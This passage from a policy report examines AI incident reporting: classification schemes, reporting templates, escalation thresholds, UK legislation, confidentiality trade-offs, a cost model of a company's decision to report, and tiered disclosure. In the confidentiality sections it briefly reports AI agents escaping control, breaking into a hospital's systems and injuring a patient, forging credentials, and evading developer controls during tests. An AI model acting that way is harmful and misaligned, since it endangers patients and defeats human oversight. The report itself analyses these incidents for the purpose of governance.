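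Classifying incidents is a further problem. The AIID hosts several classification schemes, some for the harm and others for the cause, but its editors have not applied any of them to the whole database. Sidhu and colleagues consider this less serious than conflicting definitions, because different schemes are used to answer different questions. Schemes also become outdated, and one built around the techniques used before transformers, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other".

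### Common formats for reports

In 2025, the OECD proposed a common reporting framework with 29 criteria. They cover how people were using the system, how autonomous it was and whether several systems interacted. A reporter states whether AI directly caused the harm or only contributed, and can choose from causes such as overreliance, misuse and human error. The reporter also identifies which groups suffered, such as children or businesses.

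Dixon and Frase, the Georgetown researchers, ask for more technical material, including the documents developers publish about a model and its training data. They also want to know how often the harm occurs, whether anyone can remedy it and whether the people affected could have opted out. An investigator would find all this useful, but a nurse or a small business could not supply most of it.

Sidhu and colleagues designed a template that demands less at the start:

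- The receiving body gives the first report a number, and later reports use the same number, which prevents one kind of duplicate.
- Reporters mark dates and the number of people affected as known, estimated or unknown.
- They describe what the system did separately from what they think caused it.
- The receiving body can export reports in a form that computers can read, so researchers can reclassify old cases when categories change.

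The marks for uncertainty may be the most useful part of the template, because they let an analyst leave out the guesses and check whether the trend remains. Two agencies using the template could still number the same event separately, so they would also need a shared index.

In *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, a set of slides from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, Turri (2026) proposes linking incident reports to registers of AI systems, which some governments already keep. Each entry would give a system's purpose and who is responsible for it. If the hospital, the regulator and the newspaper's readers could all find the prescription tool in one register, their three reports would point to the same entry. Turri also suggests a mandatory federal repository in the United States, so that investigators would work from verified first-hand accounts,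 and a de-identified reporting channel for engineers and whistleblowers.

### Setting a threshold for escalation

Someone also has to decide in advance which reports, or which changes in the count, should go to a higher authority. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) wrote eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response. Assessors ask, for example, whether AI was a cause, whether the incident shares a root cause with earlier ones, how severe the harm is, whether it crosses borders and whether it is reversible. They then decide whether to escalate the incident, send an alert or discard it.

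The authors applied the criteria to ten documented cases. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude. The authors wrote the criteria and also judged the cases, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have decided differently.

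In one of the discarded cases, OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. Excluding the case was consistent with the criteria, because AI had not caused the attack. But an early-warning system would need a separate rule for cases like this, in which a warning existed but did not reach anyone who could act on it.

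Gomez and colleagues identify four faults in the design of current thresholds:

| Fault | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The rule waits for proof of harm | A developer sees its model help with a weapon but cannot see what the user does next | A short list of events that always require notice, as the World Health Organization has for smallpox |
| Assessors judge each incident alone | The chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at its peak | Assess incidents with the same root cause together |
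| Nobody can measure the threshold | A developer's data do not show whether a model has infringed a fundamental right | Several measurable limits, such as 100,000 customers affected or 24 hours of disruption, as in EU financial rules |
| The rule expects an event with a beginning and an end | Chatbots may worsen some users' mental health continuously | Act on an abnormal change in the rate |

They argue that early notice without proof of harm is justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the danger and its consequences. The theft of a dangerous model's weights would be one example.

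Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. At that scale, a rule triggered by any serious harm would always be in force, while one triggered only by a single severe incident might never apply. They propose watching for a change in the rate, severity or distribution of the harm, as banks watch for fraud losses above an agreed tolerance.

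Suppose a chatbot has 700 million weekly users, of whom 0.07%, or 490,000, show these signs. If it grows to 900 million users and the share stays the same, the count rises to 630,000. If it stays at 700 million users but the share rises to 0.1%, the count reaches 700,000, and something about the chatbot or its users has changed. The second case should trigger an investigation, but the first still matters to health services, which have more people to help.

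Before anyone can set such a threshold, developers need to agree on what to measure. OpenAI counts signs of mental illness, whereas Anthropic has studied conversations that could leave users less able to direct their own lives, and the two measures only partly overlap. Developers would then have to measure continuously instead of publishing occasional studies. A regulator could choose a normal range and a limit only after developers had done both. The limit should reflect how many false alarms the regulator's staff can investigate and the smallest increase it needs to detect, as in the pooling example.

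A threshold based on change also risks treating the present level of harm as acceptable. The Bank of England avoids this by requiring financial firms to define the point at which a disruption becomes intolerable, regardless of the recent trend. An AI regulator would need a similar upper limit.

### The United Kingdom's missing overview

Shaffer Shane argued in 2024 that the British government lacked a central, up-to-date picture of AI incidents. Some regulators would collect reports in their own fields, but they would probably miss new kinds of harm from the most advanced models. Other gaps included failures in the government's own systems, such as wrongly stopping someone's benefits, and harm from AI companions and therapists. The paper asked the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology to do three things:

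- set up reporting for incidents in public services that use AI;
- ask regulators and experts where the worst gaps were;
- build a team to monitor and investigate incidents, possibly with a pilot database.

Ekaterina Almasque, an investor quoted by Computing, supported the idea but doubted the comparison with aviation. She said AI will spread into every sector, so tracking each incident will be harder and could overwhelm everyone with paperwork.

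That department no longer exists. According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport has taken over its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government is using to address AI incidents. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (12 October 2026) said ministers would consider how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, replied in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that this put no obligation on AI developers. She said reporting might apply only to the operators of essential services, whom she called the "victims".

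A week later the government proposed an amendment that would help it learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen, with detailed regulations and a consultation to follow. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government also plans to share information internationally only with the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, its intelligence alliance with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. A warning about an AI agent might therefore not reach Japan or India by this route.

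Miller, of the security company HelmGuard, writes in the opinion piece *Cyber security* that the new clause lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Companies would report near misses voluntarily, if at all. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the bill was still in Parliament four days later, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

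The bill covers cyber incidents in 12 infrastructure sectors, so even if it passes, it would not show ministers dosing errors or wrongly stopped benefits. Lord Birt proposed a single Office for Cyber Resilience with a wider remit, but Mondaq reports that the government has rejected the idea of a single regulator. British regulators would then be like the ten agencies in the example, each with a few reports, and some office would still have to combine them.

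## How the cases weigh reporting duties against confidentiality

A central office can combine only the reports it receives, and companies often have reasons not to file them. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that companies now decide how, when and what to report after an AI system breaks out. Governments encourage reports by promising confidentiality, but that promise can keep a warning from the people who need it.

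### Five kinds of confidentiality

In the infusion-pump case, a developer's AI agent got into a Chicago hospital's computers and injured a patient. A full report might contain the name of the engineer who found the logs, an account of how the developer trains its agents, the patient's medical record, the flaw that let the agent in, and an email in which a manager dismissed an earlier alert. Each item raises a different confidentiality concern.

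| What secrecy protects | Who gains | Who loses | Example of a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reporter's identity (the engineer's name) | The engineer, and colleagues who may report later | Investigators with follow-up questions; anyone the report wrongly accuses | NASA removes pilots' names after analysis |
| Trade secrets (the training method) | The developer and its investors | Researchers looking for the cause; users of other models trained the same way | California must leave trade secrets out of its yearly report |
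| Personal data (the medical record) | The patient | Doctors who want to know which patients face the most danger | Companies sharing data under the US law of 2015 must remove unrelated personal details |
| Security details (the flaw) | Every hospital with the same flaw, until it installs a fix | The same hospitals, if nobody tells them about it | China generally bars publication before the vendor has a fix |
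| The company's legal position (the email) | The company, its managers and its insurers | The patient, other victims and regulators | The US aviation regulator waives some penalties for pilots who report |

Of the five, only the company's legal position sets the company directly against the people it has harmed. Secrecy about the other four often benefits someone besides the company, so a company has an incentive to describe an embarrassing email as a trade secret or a security matter.

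The reasons for secrecy also last for different lengths of time. Hospitals need the flaw kept quiet until they have fixed it, a training method may lose its value within a few years, and the patient may want privacy for life. California's public-records exemption is permanent, so it protects the manager's email for as long as it protects the medical record. Officials could instead mark each part of a report with the interest it affects and a date for reviewing whether it should stay secret.

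Collecting less information would also help. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish the evidence a company must keep to reconstruct an incident from the part it should disclose. They warn that someone might attack a critical system just to force its operator to file a report containing valuable secrets. An attacker could also hide stolen data in a long report, or manipulate the AI agent that writes or analyses it. Confidentiality rules do little against these attacks, but a short report backed by well-protected logs gives the attacker less to steal.

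### A simple model of the choice to report

The following model is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. A company discovers an ambiguous event, one that the law may or may not require it to report. Four quantities matter:

- p, the chance that someone discovers the company's silence;
- F, the fine for staying silent;
- q, the chance that the report leaks or that someone uses it against the company;
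- L, the loss that would result.

If we ignore all other costs and benefits, the company reports when pF is greater than qL. Suppose p = 0.2, F = $1 million (the maximum in California), q = 0.1 and L = $50 million. The expected cost is then $0.2 million for silence and $5 million for reporting, so the company stays silent.

| Change | Expected cost of silence | Expected cost of reporting | Decision |
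|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.2 million | $5 million | Silence |
| Discovery becomes certain (p = 1) | $1 million | $5 million | Silence |
| Better secrecy (q = 0.003) | $0.2 million | $0.15 million | Report |
| Higher fine (F = $30 million) | $6 million | $5 million | Report |
| Three smaller changes (p = 0.4, F = $5 million, q = 0.03) | $2 million | $1.5 million | Report |

If only one number changes, reporting pays when q falls below 0.004 or the fine F rises above $25 million. Few agencies could credibly promise a q that low, because fewer than one report in 250 could leak or count against the company. California would have to raise its maximum fine 25-fold to reach $25 million, but the EU can already fine the largest developers far more than that.

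Better detection alone would not make reporting worthwhile here, because the fine is smaller than the expected cost of reporting even when discovery is certain. Changing three of the numbers moderately has the same effect as changing a single one drastically.

The fine also deters less when the law is ambiguous. If a court has an even chance of finding that the law covered the event, the expected fine halves, and F must exceed $50 million before reporting is cheaper than not reporting. A clearer definition of an incident can therefore have the same effect as a larger fine.

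Where reporting is voluntary, F is zero, and the model predicts that companies won't report if doing so carries any risk. According to Hoefer, three US agencies published voluntary practices for incident readiness and response in October 2026. Companies sometimes volunteer reports, as Anthropic did with its visa applications, so other motives must matter too.

### What the model leaves out

The most important omission is that anyone who discovers that the company stayed silent will usually discover the event too. The company may then suffer the loss L as well as the fine. If it suffers the whole loss, the expected cost of silence becomes p(F + L), which is 0.2 × $51 million, or $10.2 million. This exceeds the $5 million expected cost of reporting, so the company reports.

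In this version, staying silent is worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below about 10%. The decision then depends much more on whether managers expect discovery than on a $1 million fine. OpenAI's activity on DSEwiki became public because outside researchers uncovered it, and such cases may persuade other managers that secrets are harder to keep than they thought.

Covering up an incident can damage an organization's reputation more than the incident itself, and reporting it promptly may earn some trust. In Anthropic's case, the State Department had processed none of the applications and said the model had not compromised its systems, so the company could report the episode with fairly little harm to its reputation.

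Some managers will report because the law requires it or because they think other people are in danger, even when staying silent would cost less, but in the model they care only about money.

Staff who may speak out raise p. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) examined cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. They recommend that an AI whistleblower programme pay rewards, protect people from retaliation, accept anonymous reports, advise potential whistleblowers and have enough staff and money. All their cases involve people who spoke out, so they are weaker evidence of what would have persuaded those who stayed silent. If such a programme doubled p to 0.4, silence would cost $20.4 million in the fuller version of the model.

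**Competitors.** The model has only one company, so it leaves out how one company's decision affects others. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (Ni, Zheng and Birge, 2026) models competing firms that each see part of a shared danger. Its main example is banks detecting money laundering. A bank that flags a customer may have to pay for an investigation and reveal to competitors how it detects crime, while every bank benefits from the warning. Each bank is therefore tempted to understate what it has seen.

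If competition is fierce enough, sharing can leave everyone worse off than not sharing, because the banks pay the costs of compliance and then rely on combined reports that are understated. In the paper's simulations, compulsory sharing without better incentives achieved 56% of the greatest possible benefit, barely more than the 54% with no sharing. A scheme that rewarded firms when later evidence confirmed their reports achieved 87%.

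These figures come from a model illustrated with synthetic bank transfers, so they don't predict what would happen in AI. The reward would also be hard to copy in AI, because investigators can eventually establish whether a transfer was criminal, but they may never know whether an AI near miss would have led to harm.

### Do penalties or protection bring in more reports?

Evidence from other industries supports legal duties to report more strongly than promises of protection. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) compares two reporting systems covering hospitals in New York State. The state's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003. A national voluntary system run by the Joint Commission, an accreditation body, collected 176 from the state over a similar period.

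That gap overstates the effect of the duty, because the voluntary system covered only death, permanent harm and severe temporary harm. Still, the gap is too large to assume that voluntary reports give a full picture. The state also used its data. After it introduced new protocols, operations on the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003, although one year's change in such small numbers could be chance.

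Crash figures for cars with automated features show a similar rise. US regulators investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver-assistance systems between 2016 and 2021. After a 2021 order required manufacturers and operators to report such crashes, the regulator recorded 522 crashes involving automated driving systems in less than two years. The order explains only part of the increase, because the first figure counts investigations and the second counts reports, and more of these cars were on the road by then.

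Penalties also encourage companies to argue about definitions. Wei and Heim describe how car manufacturers answered vague requests from the same regulator by denying that defects existed or giving confusing replies. One manufacturer later recalled vehicles for the defects the regulator had identified.

The evidence for protection is weaker. The physicians said they would report more if courts could not obtain their reports, but that doesn't show they would actually do so. Fear of being identified persists even in systems where only the reporter knows who filed the report.

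A confidential system can also fail because few companies join it. The US railway regulator copied aviation's arrangement and had NASA run it, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part. Some of the 23 left because they thought the system was ineffective. Besides confidentiality, reporters need to see that someone uses their reports.

Companies that fear being sued may deliberately keep fewer records, so evidence may be missing by the time anyone decides whether to report an incident. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, describes how insurers and their customers sometimes prefer to call lawyers instead of safety engineers after an incident, and then hide what investigators find. The paper cites evidence of this in cyber insurance and predicts the same in AI. Fining a company for failing to report does not help much if nobody there has looked for the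 cause of the incident.

None of these comparisons separates the effect of a penalty from the effect of protection, and they concern different events. Legal duties work best for harm that others can see, such as a crash, while protection matters most for near misses that only the reporter knows about. EU aviation law combines the two, and Pustozerova and colleagues use it to show that a duty to report is compatible with leniency towards the reporter. They contrast it with the Biological Weapons Convention, where worries about exposing intellectual property led to under-reporting.

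*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise suggests combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary reports from the businesses and people who use their models. It says reporting will probably work better for dangers that all reporters want to reduce, or when the law offers a safe harbour.

### Safe harbours and separate agencies

A safe harbour reduces L, but it needs conditions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes one in which a company receives a reduced penalty or immunity if it finds a violation through systematic audits, discloses it promptly and corrects it. The protection can exclude serious cases and bad faith. Without those limits, a company could knowingly release a dangerous product and avoid punishment by reporting it.

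Protection from regulators alone may not make reporting cheaper than silence. If half of the $50 million loss in the simple model came from regulators and half from lawsuits and lost customers, full immunity from regulators would halve the expected cost of reporting to $2.5 million, still far above the $0.2 million cost of silence. Protection from lawsuits would close more of the gap, but victims would lose compensation.

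One compromise is to bar plaintiffs from using the report in court but let them prove the same facts in other ways. The patient in Chicago could not show a court the report, but could still demand the developer's original logs and the manager's email. The protection should cover only what the company wrote for the authority. If it also covered existing records, a company could make damaging evidence unusable by attaching it to a report.

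Separating learning from enforcement reduces q, because the body that receives the report cannot punish the sender. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposes a voluntary reporting hub of this kind at NIST, which sets standards but does not enforce the law. The hub would cost an estimated $10–25 million a year. People who report could reveal their identity only to the hub's staff, and those who let it share a redacted version of their report would get earlier or fuller access to other people's reports.

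That reward addresses a weakness of the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, under which members can benefit from warnings without contributing any. But under the proposal, the hub's staff might also pass incidents to the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which a company's lawyers would see as a reason not to report. Croxton and colleagues want steps to minimise retribution but do not specify them. The hub could pass on only a description of the hazard and keep the report to itself, with published exceptions for crimes and deaths.

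California is moving the opposite way on workplace accidents. National Law Review's *Understanding California AB 2321, Part 1* reports that from 1 January 2027, the state's workplace safety agency must immediately notify its investigations bureau and the appropriate prosecutors when it learns of a serious injury, illness or exposure. This applies even if the employer supplied the information.

The change is easier to justify for factory accidents than it would be for AI near misses. Fire and police agencies that respond to an accident must report it themselves, so an employer gains little by staying silent. When a model tries to evade its developer's controls during a test, no outside agency responds, and the developer's staff may be the only people who know. Sending their reports directly to prosecutors could discourage them from reporting and leave the authorities with no other source.

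### Three events at five companies

De-identification works well for NASA, which receives nearly 12,000 reports a month, because a report could have come from so many sources, but it works badly when only a few companies could be involved. Suppose one of California's yearly incident reports covers three events at three different companies, all from a known group of five developers, without naming the companies. If every combination of three companies is equally likely at first, a reader can narrow them down as follows.

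| What the reader knows | Combinations left | Chance for each company still in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Only that there were three events | 10 | 60% |
| The reader also works for one of the five, which had no event | 4 | 75% |
| Newspapers have also covered two of the events and named the companies | 2 | 50% |
| The report also mentions that the third event involved a robot, and only one remaining company makes robots | 1 | 100% |

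Cal OES could delete the reference to the robot, but other robot makers need that detail. Deleting every name does not help, because most of the clues come from outside the report. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from pseudonymised or combined data. Secrecy also harms the two companies that had no event, because readers without inside knowledge initially give each of them a 60% chance of having had one.

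Differential privacy offers more precise protection. It adds random noise to published figures so that adding or removing any one record changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε gives more privacy and requires more noise. For a simple count, the usual method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε.

Suppose a reader who knows every other record thinks there is a 50% chance that one particular event is in the data. The table shows how far publishing one noisy count could raise that estimate, and how often the count would be wrong by more than two.

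| ε | Highest possible estimate after publication | Chance that the count is off by more than two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 37% |
| 1 | 73% | 14% |
| 2 | 88% | 2% |

An error of two hardly matters in a count of 3,000, but it could make three events appear as one or five. The guarantee also covers only a single event in a single publication. If one company had three events, hiding all of them would take three times as much noise, and each further table the agency published would weaken the protection.

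Differential privacy can help against readers who manipulate the data. Suppose an agency publishes a category only when it contains at least three reports, and a competitor files two false reports. If the category appears, the competitor knows that someone else has filed one too. Pustozerova and colleagues warn of such attacks on combined figures. Adding suitable random noise, as differential privacy does, would make the category's appearance much weaker evidence of another report.

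One recommendation is to use standard categories without narrative text, each broad enough to contain a sufficient number of reports. Finer categories would either identify someone or have counts too small to distinguish from the noise that differential privacy adds. With three events a year, even one category for all of them may be too small. Differential privacy also cannot hide what newspapers have already published, and a hospital cannot learn from it which flaw to fix. It suits large numbers of similar reports, such as those from a model's users. For serious incidents at a handful of developers, it is more honest not to promise anonymity, and to control who reads each part of a report and when.

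### Different readers at different times

Tiered disclosure gives each group the information it can use. For the infusion-pump case, the tiers might look like this.

| Reader | What they receive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators at the receiving body | The full report, with access to the logs and the people involved | Immediately |
| Hospitals with the same pumps | A warning, and instructions for disconnecting the pumps from the network | Immediately |
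| The pumps' manufacturer and other AI developers | The flaw and the safeguards that failed | Within a day for the manufacturer; within days for developers |
| Approved outside researchers | The report and logs, without the patient's details | Once hospitals have fixed the flaw |
| The public | The developer's name, the cause and what the company changed | After a year, unless officials publish a reason for further delay |

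The hospitals can disconnect a pump without knowing the developer's training methods or even its name. Researchers need the logs, but they can usually wait until the repair is done. Pustozerova and colleagues support a similar division, with different levels of detail for public release, reproducing the incident and court cases.

If a publication date is fixed, officials must justify keeping information secret beyond it, whereas California's permanent exemption means others must argue for releasing it. But delaying publication only postpones part of the company's loss, and each additional reader makes a leak more likely. Companies may therefore resist the later tiers of disclosure even if they accept the first.

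The injured patient needs a separate rule, because the public version might appear after the deadline for a lawsuit. The authority should tell victims that an AI system was involved as soon as it has established this, even while it keeps the technical details secret.

### The case against secrecy

The simplest objection to secrecy is that it leaves people in danger without warning. Wei and Heim report that manufacturers have obtained confidential settlements and protective orders that kept product defects from the public. Later buyers could not learn from these cases about dangers already known to the company, the victim and the judge.

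A warning can be issued without including the report, as supporters of confidentiality can point out, but someone must have a duty to issue it. California's law does not require anyone to warn hospitals. Such a duty would help the hospitals more than publishing the report a year later.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the system works. According to GovAI, California officials said that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. They evidently did not accept that the agents' forged credentials brought the attack under the law's rule on deception. People could question the decision only because the attack was already public. When a company and an agency privately agree that an event falls below the threshold, nobody else can challenge them.

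Officials could instead give independent reviewers access to confidential reports. GovAI notes that the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation. Reviewers chosen by companies may also withhold criticism. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Newsom's experts suggested that state officials assign the evaluations so that auditors would not depend on the companies for future work.

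A regulator may also receive a warning and do nothing, as the US aviation regulator did before the Washington collision. If the reports are secret, the press and possible victims cannot pressure it to act. The law could require the agency to answer each serious report by a deadline and publish the number of overdue answers, which would reveal no trade secrets. An auditor who answers to the legislature could read a sample of reports the agency closed without action. This adds some risk of a leak, but a few auditors are a small addition to the staff who already have access.

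Much of the argument for secrecy applies only to reports from companies. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that the spread of agents and freely downloadable models makes independent incident reporting urgent. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers demonstrated a worm (a program that copies itself between computers) that was powered by such models and changed its strategy as it spread.

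When people run a model on their own computers, its developer may have no logs and no way to notice an attack. The first warning will probably come from a victim or a researcher, who may need protection from retaliation but usually has no trade secrets to keep. Confidentiality rules written to reassure developers should still let victims and researchers publish what they find, with a delay when details of an unfixed flaw would help attackers.
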